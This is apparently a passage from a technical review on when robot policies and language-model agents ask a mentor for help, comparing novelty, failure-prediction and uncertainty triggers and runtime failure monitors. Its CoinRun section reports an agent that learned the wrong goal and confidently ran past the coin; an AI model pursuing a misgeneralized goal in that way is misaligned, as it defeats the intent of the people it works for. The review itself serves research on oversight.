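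## Novelty, predicted failure or both: comparisons on robots and in games

A robot can fail at a step it has practised many times and cope well in an unfamiliar state. A robot that asks for help when a state is novel will therefore often ask at different moments from one that asks when it predicts failure. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of the two in *ThriftyDAgger*, training robots to ask in response to novelty, predicted failure or either one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, still uses ThriftyDAgger as its example of a robot that requests help.

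### Two scores and a budget

A robot using ThriftyDAgger learns by imitating a mentor, who takes control when the robot asks. Its policy is an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the mentor's actions. The novelty score is the variance of the actions the networks propose in the current state, so this part of the trigger for asking for help is reactive.

The risk score is the estimated chance that the robot will fail at its task if it continues with its own policy. The robot learns this score the way it would learn a risk critic, except that the function predicts success and the score is 1 minus that prediction. With γ = 0.9999, a success 175 steps ahead keeps 98% of its weight, so discounting hardly limits how early the trigger can fire.

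The robot asks for help if either its novelty score or its risk score is above the threshold for that score. The mentor chooses how often the robot should ask, such as on 1% of steps, and each threshold is then set so that 1% of the states visited so far score above it. In one experiment with a 1% target, the robot asked because of novelty on 1.15% of steps and because of risk on 0.79%.

The budget limits how often the robot asks for help but doesn't prevent needless requests. A robot that has mastered its task would still ask at about the same rate, because some states always have the highest scores. Cai and colleagues criticize fixed request rates for this reason.

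The robot takes control back when its proposed action is close to the mentor's and its risk score is below the median for the states it has visited. How soon this happens affects what Hoque and colleagues call supervisor burden:

burden = C × (L + I)

C is the number of requests, I is the average number of actions the mentor takes per request, and L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in actions. If L is 30, ten two-action requests take as much time as 320 actions, while two ten-action requests take only as much as 80.

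### Peg insertion and block stacking

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Each version of the robot started with 30 demonstrations and practised for 10,000 steps, with a person helping when it asked. The researchers then tested the robots with and without help. For comparison, they also trained a robot while a person watched constantly and decided when to step in.

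| Who or what decides | Success without help | Success with help | Requests per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 |
| Predicted failure alone | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |
| Both | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |
| The mentor | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 |

With help, novelty alone did better than predicted failure alone, but it also triggered more requests, 30 in its 20 runs compared with 12. The samples are small, and if the two triggers were equally good, a performance gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The gap between 18 and 20 successes could easily be due to chance.

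The last column leaves out failed runs, which is misleading for predicted failure. The robot using that trigger made only 4 of its 12 requests in its 12 successful runs. It made the other 8 in its 8 failed runs, where the mentor took an average of about 16 of the 175 actions, so the trigger did respond to runs that were going wrong. The figures don't show whether it fired too late or the robot took control back too soon.

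The training runs provide larger samples, because the robot could also ask for help during training. The researchers repeated the training on a harder task, in which the arm had to stack one block on another.

| Trigger | Peg insertion, training runs with help | Block stacking, training runs with help | Block stacking after training, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 72 of 81 | 47 of 79 | 31 of 100 |
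| Predicted failure alone | 62 of 80 | 23 of 69 | 8 of 100 |
| Both | 76 of 86 | 111 of 120 | 52 of 100 |

Predicted failure alone came last again. In block stacking, combining novelty and predicted failure worked much better than novelty alone, although both versions asked for help about 1.3 times per run.

### What else differed between the versions

The robot with both triggers also received much more teaching than the robot with novelty alone. While learning to insert pegs, they made 84 and 87 requests respectively, but the mentor took about 4,150 actions for the robot with both triggers and 940 for the other. The novelty-only robot also ignored predicted failure when deciding whether to take back control, so its mentor acted for about 11 steps per request instead of 49. The robot with both triggers succeeded without help 73 times, compared with 49 for the novelty-only robot, but this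 may be because the mentor taught it for longer, not because it asked at better times.

The burden formula gives 84L + 4,150 for both triggers together and 87L + 940 for novelty alone, where L is the mentor's time per switch, measured in actions. Using both triggers is less of a burden only if each switch takes the mentor more time than about 1,070 actions.

Each version also trained its own policy, in a single training run. Two robots that each succeed in 49 of 100 runs may fail in different places, and a robot may be easier to rescue from some of those places than from others. A cleaner test would attach each trigger to the same trained policy and set the thresholds so that the robot asks for help equally often with each trigger.

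Failure in these experiments meant that the robot ran out of time, so the mentor could usually still correct its mistakes. The peg simulation paused while it waited for the mentor's next action. A late request therefore did little harm, which removes the main disadvantage of a reactive trigger, so the results don't show which trigger would be better at preventing an irreversible error.

### Predicting disagreement with the mentor

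Some older methods ask when the robot would probably act differently from its mentor. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) tested one such method, SafeDAgger, on a simulated racing car. A network predicts whether the car's steering will differ too much from the mentor's. The mentor was a program that knew the exact position of every car. With its help, even a car that had learned only from the initial examples drove perfectly. The mentor drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

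Zhang and Cho also tried a version in which the network predicted disagreement one second ahead. They report a similar trend from this single run but give no figures.

Disagreement between a learner and its mentor can be a poor guide to danger. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) compared a rule based on this disagreement with one based on novelty, measured by how much an ensemble's members differed over which action to take. The learner had to balance a simulated pendulum, and each rule let it act in the same share of all possible states. The novelty rule let it act in states close to those in its training data. The disagreement rule also let it act in scattered states, many of them dangerous, where its action matched the mentor's by chance.

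In a second test with fixed thresholds, the novelty rule had no failures in 30 repetitions, while the disagreement rule had some failures even with a stricter threshold. This comparison was less balanced, because the disagreement rule let the learner act in many times as many states. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that familiar states aren't always safe, since some tasks require the mentor to regularly pass close to danger. ThriftyDAgger's risk score is meant to cover such cases.

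The rule for ending help can matter as much as the rule for requesting it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, compared two robots that folded fabric and used the same kind of trigger to ask for help. One followed SafeDAgger, taking control back as soon as its network predicted agreement with the mentor, and succeeded in 2 of 10 runs. The other waited until its proposed action was close to what the mentor actually did, and succeeded in 8 of 10. It needed 43 actions from the mentor instead of 34, but control switched 21 times instead of 53. In both of its failures, this second robot hadn't asked for help when it should have.

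The ThriftyDAgger researchers tested these methods on ten people, each of whom supervised three simulated peg-inserting robots while playing a card-matching game.

| Method | Pegs inserted | Times the person took over | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| Person watches all three robots | 5.1 | 10.6 | No card game |

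Participants found SafeDAgger frustrating because the robots kept asking for help in very similar states. ThriftyDAgger did better than even the people who watched the robots constantly, probably because following three robots at once is hard. The study didn't test novelty and predicted failure separately, so it can't show which of them led to ThriftyDAgger's better results.

### An agent that asked after its mistake

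All these triggers depend on a robot in trouble having a high score of some kind. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that gets into trouble without one. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns the wrong goal because it coincides with the right one during training. In the video game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often jumped over it and continued to the wall.

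The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The researchers tried five measures of the first agent's uncertainty about which action to take, including the probability of the most likely action and the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. They varied the thresholds for asking and compared the methods across 1,000 levels, with each method asking for help on the same share of steps.

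The agent got more coins with any of the five measures than when it never asked for help, even if it asked very rarely, and no measure was clearly better than the others. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself.

These measures record only how strongly the policy prefers one action over others. Going right had always led to reward in training, so the policy can give it a probability of 97% even when the coin is somewhere else. The members of an ensemble trained on the same levels might well all favor going right, because nothing in their data separates "reach the coin" from "reach the wall". A risk critic trained on those levels could also predict success all the way to the wall. An agent that kept both goals as hypotheses, as Kosoy's agent does with its theories, could ask for help as soon as the two goals required different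 actions.

Trinh and colleagues also tried a novelty trigger based on Deep SVDD, a network that measures how far an observation lies from the centre of the training data. This trigger did better than the uncertainty measures, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the image. But asking at random worked about as well as the best novelty trigger and clearly better than the uncertainty measures. The researchers suspect that random requests worked well because more of them came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

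To see how much better a trigger could be, they trained two policies directly on the new levels to decide when to ask for help. The one that received the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. If so, no trigger that relies on that representation alone can detect that the coin has moved.

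### Nineteen environments

The result for random asking also appeared outside CoinRun. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, deducts a penalty from the agent's reward for every step on which the mentor acts and combines the results for a range of penalties. At the highest penalty, an agent that leaves everything to the mentor gets a reward of about zero. The methods face the same penalties but make different numbers of requests.

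The agent never encounters the mentor or the test levels during training, so the researchers had to choose thresholds using stand-ins. A weaker copy of the agent took the agent's role, and the agent itself acted as the mentor. This worked fairly well, since choosing thresholds under the real test conditions improved results very little in most environments.

No method won consistently, and the most successful ones came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Uncertainty about the action did significantly better than novelty, again measured with Deep SVDD, in 10 environments. This result may understate how well novelty can work, because Danesh and colleagues did not tune Deep SVDD's standard settings.

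One of the grid mazes comes closer to the problem of irreversible errors, because the agent dies if it steps into lava. In that maze, a novelty trigger and a trigger based on the gap between the two most likely actions both came close to the best result obtained with full access to the test conditions.

Most of the harder environments left much more room for improvement. Policies for asking that trained on the test levels with the real mentor did substantially better than ordinary methods in 10 of the 19 environments. On a task of packing pairs of objects, the weakest of these policies scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method 0.73. The policies learn from the total reward of a run, so they can learn to ask early if that increases the reward later. But they also practised under the test conditions, so the gap doesn't measure the value of looking ahead.

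### The same policy with different triggers

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison because it tests every trigger starting from the same trained policy. Its own trigger uses a general-purpose model that watches the robot and estimates how much of the task is complete. The robot asks for help when this estimate drops sharply or stops rising. The paper compares this trigger on a real robot arm with ThriftyDAgger and with Diff-DAgger, which measures uncertainty about the proposed action. For each alarm, a person judged whether a mentor could still have saved the run at that point.

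They combined the results in a score:

score = share of runs that succeeded or could still have been saved / (1 + share of runs with a request)

In one task, the robot had to take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket, and the starting policy succeeded in 15 of 20 runs by itself. If the scores come from the same 20 runs, each is compatible with only one pair of whole numbers:

| Trigger | Score | Runs with a request | Runs that succeeded or could have been saved | Needless requests, at least |
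|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-DAgger | 0.588 | 14 | 20 | 9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.526 | 18 | 20 | 13 |
| Diff-DAgger | 0.545 | 13 | 18 | 8 |

ThriftyDAgger asked for help in time whenever the robot needed it, but it also asked in at least 13 of the 15 runs that would have gone well without help. Li and colleagues write that their trigger rarely fires during successful behaviour. That claim doesn't fit these figures, although their trigger did need fewer requests than ThriftyDAgger to save every run.

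In simulation, Li and colleagues also compared the triggers by balanced accuracy and by how early the alarm came in failed runs. Reward-DAgger reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on all four tasks, higher than any of the five other methods. But higher accuracy required more evidence and so a later alarm. Across the four tasks, the average alarm came 28% of the way to the time limit at a balanced accuracy of 0.90, and 38% of the way at 0.95. Li and colleagues describe their method as reactive and warn that this limits its use where failures are hard to recover from. They suggest adding a world model so that the robot can ask for help before it makes the mistake.

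## Whether earlier alarms prevent failures

Reward-DAgger reached higher accuracy only by raising its alarms later, and other monitors for learned robot policies face the same tradeoff. Researchers usually rate a monitor by the share of failing runs it catches, the share of good runs in which it raises a false alarm, and the time of its first alarm in a failing run. These figures don't measure whether an alarm prevents a failure, which depends on what happens after the alarm. An interruption can also spoil a run that would have gone well.

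### Scoring accuracy and earliness together

Balanced accuracy ignores time, so a monitor can score well by waiting until a run is almost over. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues therefore proposed time-weighted accuracy. A caught failure earns a credit of 1 − t instead of 1, where t is the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the time limit. A missed failure earns 0. The score is then

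½ × (average credit over failing runs + share of good runs without an alarm)

Two very different monitors can get the same score:

| Monitor | Failures caught | First alarm | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and noisy | 90% | 20% of the way | 40% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Late and precise | 90% | 60% of the way | 4% | 0.93 | 0.66 |

If the point of no return comes halfway through the run, only the early monitor can prevent a failure. If it comes at 90%, both alarms probably leave enough time, and the early monitor interrupts ten times as many good runs with no benefit. The score is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the point of no return. It also gives failing and good runs equal weight, however rare failures are. A monitor that catches every failure at the last moment, with no false alarms, scores 0.5, the same as one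 that never fires.

*PREFAIL* (2026), a study of robots that lift and place objects, uses a stricter test. An alarm counts as correct only if it comes while intervening can still help. A later alarm counts as a false positive, even though the run fails. Unlike time-weighted accuracy, which would score the earliest alarm highest, the study favors the latest alarm that comes in time, because the robot gets more of its work done before it stops.

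### FIPER: two warnings before an alarm

Römer and colleagues designed their monitor, FIPER, for policies that learn a distribution of actions from human demonstrations and sample short action sequences from it. FIPER raises an alarm when the camera images are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions also vary widely.

FIPER measures novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed, random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on images from successful runs. Their outputs are similar on familiar images but usually differ on unfamiliar ones, because the second network wasn't trained on images like those.

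FIPER measures scatter by drawing many action sequences for the same image and estimating their entropy. Entropy stays low if the proposals form a few tight clusters and rises if they spread out. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may propose two very different paths, which gives a high variance even if both are good.

FIPER sums each score over the most recent steps so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm. It raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds, because robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes and their actions can be scattered even in successful runs. Neither score predicts later states, so FIPER is a reactive trigger, even though its name stands for failure prediction at runtime.

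The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They provoked failures by changing, for example, the block sizes or the rope's starting position. FIPER's average time-weighted accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.56 to 0.60 for four earlier methods.

They also tried a variant that fires when either score exceeds its threshold:

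| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | First alarm, share of time limit | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Both scores | Set from each run's peak | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Either score | Set from each run's peak | 93% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Either score | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.51 |

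FIPER caught 91% of failures even when it required both warnings, but it also raised an alarm in about a third of good runs. Its thresholds limited false alarms at each moment, not over a whole run, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. FIPER caught only 59% of failures with thresholds set from each run's peak, which do have a guarantee under familiar conditions.

In a comparison of the best version of each rule, the either-or variant raised its first alarm earlier by a tenth of the time limit. It caught slightly more failures, but false alarms rose from 35% to 57% of good runs. Römer and colleagues recommend this variant where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive objects, which is good advice if stopping is harmless.

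### Detecting a failure or predicting one

Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced another monitor, Sentinel, in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). It combines two detectors, and either can raise the alarm.

One detector, called STAC, looks for erratic behaviour. The policy plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds up the differences over the run. A robot that stalls or steadily does the wrong thing has consistent plans, so STAC often misses it. To catch these failures, the other detector uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge from the video so far whether the robot is making progress.

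In simulated tests made up mainly of stalled or misdirected runs, STAC alone caught 44% of failures and the full Sentinel system caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten good runs. Its first alarm came after 9.6 seconds on average. In his dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them. Detecting a failure as it occurs may be enough when a robot has stalled, but it wouldn't prevent a robot from dropping a plate.

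Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare. On the T-pushing task, STAC had a balanced accuracy above 0.90 in Agia's tests, but 0.71 when Römer and colleagues tested it on data from Agia's study. Römer and colleagues had tuned every method for time-weighted accuracy.

ReAP, which combines a failure detector with a prediction of how the scene will look after the proposed actions, comes closer to an anticipatory trigger. Liu and colleagues compared it with eight other monitors, including FIPER and STAC, on four combinations of robot policies and simulated tasks. ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy on all four, with an average of 0.71 compared with 0.61 for FIPER. In failing runs, ReAP's first alarm came on average 40% of the way through, and FIPER's came at 60%. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

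Looking ahead contributed little to this result. The detector, which uses only the current image, averaged 0.68 alone, the predictor averaged 0.69, and the two together averaged 0.71. The predictor predicts at most ten steps ahead, in runs that can last more than 500 steps, and longer predictions worked slightly worse.

How the researchers labelled their training data mattered much more. They gave each failed run a risk that rose steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. When they instead labelled every moment of a failed run as a failure, the detector's average first alarm moved from 45% of the way through the run to 95%.

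ReAP raises an alarm if either its detector or its predictor does, which worked better than requiring both. In one test with 75 failing and 75 good runs, the either-or rule caught 62 failures with 21 false alarms, while requiring both caught 41 failures with 6 false alarms. The choice would be less clear if failures were rarer. At the same rates, if 100 runs in 1,000 failed, the either-or rule would catch 28 more failures than requiring both, but interrupt 180 more good runs.

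Liu and colleagues also had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began. With one robot policy, ReAP's alarms came an average of 8% of the run before that moment, while FIPER's came 49% after it. With another policy, ReAP's alarms were 5% early and FIPER's were 18% late. These averages cover only the failures that each monitor detected.

An alarm can precede a failure by coincidence. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the faster of two monitors raised 29% to 38% of its alarms before the failure began, compared with 7% to 21% for the slower one. Some of these early alarms may be ones that would have gone off anyway, in runs that happened to fail.

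ReAP was much weaker on three tasks left out of its training. Its time-weighted accuracy on them was 0.57, not far above the 0.5 of a monitor that never raises an alarm. FIPER scored 0.55. Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on real robots that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. They recorded the alarms but let the robots carry on, so the experiment can't show whether the alarms would have prevented any failures.

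### Going back to the moment of the alarm

To measure how much an alarm helps, researchers need to know how the same run would have ended with and without an intervention. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation. They saved the complete state of the robot and its policy every eight or ten steps, then restarted from each saved state several times with small random disturbances. In some restarts the policy continued, while in others the arm first followed a fixed recovery script: pause, put down anything it was holding and pull back.

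They called a state recoverable if the estimated chance of finishing the task in the remaining time was at least 50%. Of one policy's 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a state that was recoverable if the policy just continued, and 34 contained one if the robot could also use the script. In the other 32, neither response was likely to work, however early the alarm came.

In those 34 runs, the last recoverable state typically came around step 64 of 220. One monitor, which fired when the arm was no longer moving noticeably, raised its alarm at step 133 on average in failing runs. Most alarms from the other monitors also came too late for the run to succeed by simply continuing, but so did about three-quarters of alarms raised at random times.

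The point of no return therefore depends on the response. A better recovery script would move it later, and a bad one can be worse than letting the policy continue. When the researchers weakened a policy by adding noise to its actions, 51 of 87 failures contained a state that was recoverable if the policy continued, but only 41 contained one that was recoverable with the script.

The researchers also calculated whether it pays to stop after an alarm, reset the scene and start again. They assumed that a reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs. For the monitor that watches for a lack of movement, the calculation for 1,000 runs goes as follows:

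- About 137 runs would fail. The monitor catches 121 of them, on average 87 steps before the time limit. Each early stop saves time worth 0.09 resets, or about 11 resets in total.
- A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because someone has to reset the scene and the robot has to do the task again.
- The savings therefore pay for about nine false alarms, or 1% of the 863 good runs.
- The monitor actually raises false alarms in 7.25% of good runs. These 63 alarms cost about 78 resets.

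Even if a detector stopped every failing run at its first step, it would have to keep false alarms to at most 2% to 3.3% of good runs.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested several monitors in this way. The monitors came out ahead on standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. When the researchers compared costs instead, none of 15 comparisons showed a monitor to be clearly better than never intervening. One reason is that every failing run in the study lasted until the time limit. A score that only counted steps could therefore separate failing runs from good ones perfectly without giving any useful warning.

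The result depends on the assumed losses. A failure in this study wastes time but breaks nothing. If each failure also caused damage worth about 0.6 resets, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the same monitor would roughly break even. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the monitors' added losses by a factor of 3 to 13, though still not enough to show a benefit. With a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, one monitor reduced total losses slightly.

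### Interruptions that spoil good runs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found a similar gap between prediction and prevention in language-model agents. They trained a small language model as a risk critic that checked every step. Given one failing and one successful example, it rated the failing one riskier about 94% of the time.

When the estimated risk exceeded 60%, the system interrupted the agent. It either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The agent could take at most 15 actions, and the system could interrupt it up to three times. The researchers tested both kinds of interruption, each with and without a correction for overconfidence in the critic's estimates.

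| Tasks | Agent | Success without interruptions | Success with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (HotPotQA) | Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–38% |
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | Qwen-3-8B | 6% | 7–9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 15% | 13–16% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16% | 15–17% |

On the questions, interruptions never raised the success rate, and they lowered MiniMax's by more than 25 percentage points. On the household tasks, which the agents nearly always failed anyway, interruptions raised Qwen's success rate by up to 2.8 points.

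The earliest interruptions were the harmful ones. In every run that failed because of interruptions, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. On one question, Qwen immediately had the correct year, 1974, but after three interruptions and a long search it answered 2004. MiniMax often used up all its steps without answering, and the share of its runs with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

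The critic's timing was hardly better than chance. Qwen succeeded on 51% of the questions in one run with the critic, and on 49% when interruptions were equally frequent but random. Allowing interruptions only after step 5 gave 53%, still below the 57% without any interruptions. On the household tasks, however, waiting until after step 5 removed the benefit of interrupting. Early interruptions therefore helped when the agent was likely to fail and did harm when it was likely to succeed.

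### When intervening pays

Vasudev and colleagues express this tradeoff with three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervening pays only if

p > d / (r + d)

In one set of 100 questions, Qwen failed 42 without interruptions. Interruptions corrected 7 of these failures (17%) but turned 11 of the 58 successes (19%) into failures. At these rates, interruptions improve accuracy only if more than 53% of runs would fail without them. Here 42% did, so interruptions caused a net loss of four correct answers.

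A pilot study of 50 household tasks found a failure rate of 89%, a rescue rate of 12% and a spoiling rate of 56%. The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so intervening should help. In 1,000 runs, it would rescue 107 of 890 failures and spoil 62 of 110 successes, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The full test showed a smaller gain of 1 to 3 points. One pass through 50 tasks contains only five or six successes, so the spoiling rate in such a pilot is a rough estimate.

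The formula holds by definition for the runs that supplied its rates, but it can predict later runs only if the rates stay similar. The paper's pooled rates also need some caution. For GLM, they show 58 rescued runs and 13 spoiled ones on two sets of question-answering tasks, which would be a clear gain, but GLM's success rate didn't rise on either set.

A perfect critic would interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so d would be zero. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that such a critic would raise success on the questions by only 4 to 8 points, because most interrupted runs would still fail.

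The same formula shows what an earlier alarm is worth. If an intervention affects only runs with an alarm, r is the share of failures caught times the chance that intervening rescues a caught run. Similarly, d is the false-alarm rate times the chance that intervening spoils a good run. Take FIPER's figures for both rules and suppose that 200 of 1,000 runs would fail. Suppose also that intervening rescues half of the caught runs after the later alarm and 60% after the earlier one. (These rescue rates, and the spoiling rates in the table, are invented.)

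| | Both scores | Either score |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm, share of time limit | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Failing runs caught | 182 | 186 |
| Failing runs rescued | 91 | 112 |
| Good runs interrupted | 280 | 456 |
| Net gain if 10% of interruptions spoil a good run | 63 | 66 |
| Net gain if 20% of interruptions spoil a good run | 35 | 21 |

The earlier alarm is slightly better if interruptions are fairly harmless and clearly worse if they aren't. The choice depends mainly on how much an earlier alarm raises the chance of a rescue, which the studies of FIPER, Sentinel and ReAP don't measure.

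A question to a mentor may do much less harm than the interruptions in these experiments. The critic's warning indicated only that the agent might fail, whereas a mentor who sees that nothing is wrong can tell the agent to carry on.

In *Body and Soul* (2026), a supervising model called Astra could give a robot policy new instructions. Astra rescued 55% of runs in which the policy had performed inconsistently, but only 20% of execution failures on tasks that the policy had never completed by itself. It also intervened in all 11 runs that the policy had completed alone but failed under supervision. In one of them, it may have misclassified normal work as a stall when it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using. Astra intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that the policy failed both with and without supervision; it had usually detected a problem, but its corrections didn't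 solve it.

Alarms can still save money even when they don't keep a run from failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system by Wang and colleagues that restarts unpromising runs of language-model agents. The system cut the text the agents processed by 15% to 20% and raised false alarms in 5% of good runs.

A restart also gives the agent another attempt, which may succeed by luck. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, therefore recommends giving each response to an alarm the same number of attempts when comparing them. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, running each agent twice without interruptions and always keeping the better answer would have raised success on the questions by 7 to 11 points. That is more than a perfect critic would have gained for any of the three agents, though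 keeping the better answer requires a reliable way to identify it.

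## When language-model agents should ask or stop

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, edit a file or send a message. You can run an agent twice on a question and keep the better answer, but an agent that has paid a bill or sent an email can't take it back and try again. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books flights. It should ask about dates, budget and layovers while it is still searching, because a booking may be costly to undo.

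### Text, tools and irreversible actions

A language-model agent's state includes the whole conversation so far. Two long conversations almost never match word for word, so an agent that counted its visits to each state would find nearly every state new. The distance between states is also hard to define. "Delete the old draft" and "delete the old drafts" differ by one letter, but the second request could destroy much more. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that comparing actions is harder than comparing sentences, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task.

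Most triggers for language-model agents therefore rely on the model's confidence rather than on novelty. Confidence is measured by how strongly the model favors its own output over alternatives, or by asking the model how confident it is. These triggers can miss mistakes because a model can be confident and wrong, as the CoinRun agent was when it ran past the coin.

A designer can often tell in advance which of an agent's tools could do lasting damage. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, sort an agent's options into asking the user, searching without changing anything, acting reversibly and committing to something irreversible. The designer could require approval before every irreversible call. But this rule would interrupt correct payments as well as wrong ones, and it is hard to apply to a general command line, which can both list files and delete them.

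### Handing uncertain steps to a larger model

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) use a large language model as the mentor of a smaller, cheaper one. At each step, the small model reasons in writing and then names an action, giving a probability p to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. In the version that worked best, the uncertainty score is the average of −log p over the action's tokens. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 score 0.25, while four at 0.9 score 0.11. If the score exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action. This trigger is reactive because it uses no forecast.

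The researchers had another model label 2,411 steps as right or wrong. A wrong step scored higher than a right one 68% of the time (an AUROC of 0.68) when the score covered the action and 62% when it covered the reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. They therefore scored only the action and set the threshold so that the small model would call the large one about five times per run.

The table shows results for one pair of models, Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2, on simulated household tasks and a puzzle in which the agent must find a key and open a door.

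| Who chooses the actions | Household tasks | Cost of household tasks | Key puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 68% | $9 | 86% |
| Small model, with calls at random | 77% | $14 | 93% |
| Small model, with calls when uncertain | 81% | $16 | 95% |
| Large model | 78% | $45 | 99% |

On the household tasks, the small model matched the large one at about a third of the cost by handing it roughly 15% of steps, chosen by uncertainty. But handing over steps at random produced about 70% of the improvement. The remaining four-point difference could be due to chance in 400 runs, although choosing steps by uncertainty also beat choosing them at random with the other pairs of models.

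In the household tasks, most of the calls came late. The small model became more uncertain as it went further down a wrong path, so the trigger often fired after the first mistakes. A late call can still help the agent find a mug, but it can't undo an email that the agent sent ten steps earlier.

### Spending a limited number of requests

A trigger can also use predicted failure, as a risk critic does. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate an agent's chance of success from each state. The agent, a small language model, had to follow vague instructions to find objects in a simulated home while people moved things around. A better-trained model of the same size could choose an action for it.

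The estimates were good at identifying tasks that the agent should abandon, but asking for help whenever they fell below a threshold worked poorly. After the second model took one helpful action, the estimated chance of success rose above the threshold and the agent took over again. It soon got back into difficulty and asked again, so the two models kept alternating without getting past the difficult part of the task.

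To avoid this, the agent has to consider what will happen after it gets help. Min and colleagues first recorded what happened with and without help on 1,000 training tasks, calling the helper at random steps. They then set a price r for each request and calculated when asking was worthwhile, which is roughly when

extra chance of success > r × extra requests

Suppose that asking now raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points but leads to two more requests in total, including later ones. The agent should then ask only if r is below 0.1. Raising r leads to fewer requests, so the researchers could adjust it to fit a budget without collecting new data. They also trained a language model to imitate the calculated decisions, so that it could decide in states missing from the records.

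| When the agent asks | Tasks completed, of 40 | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 0 |
| At random steps | 19 | 1.1 |
| When predicted failure exceeds a threshold | 17 | 1.0 |
| When the trained model decides | 25 | 1.0 |
| At every step | 27 | 7.8 |

The trained model nearly matched the result of constant help with about an eighth of the requests. But with only 40 tasks, its lead over random requests could be due to chance. The simple threshold did better on an easier set of tasks. With it, the agent completed 23 of 40 tasks and made 3.2 requests per task, compared with 24 tasks and 1.6 requests per task with the trained model.

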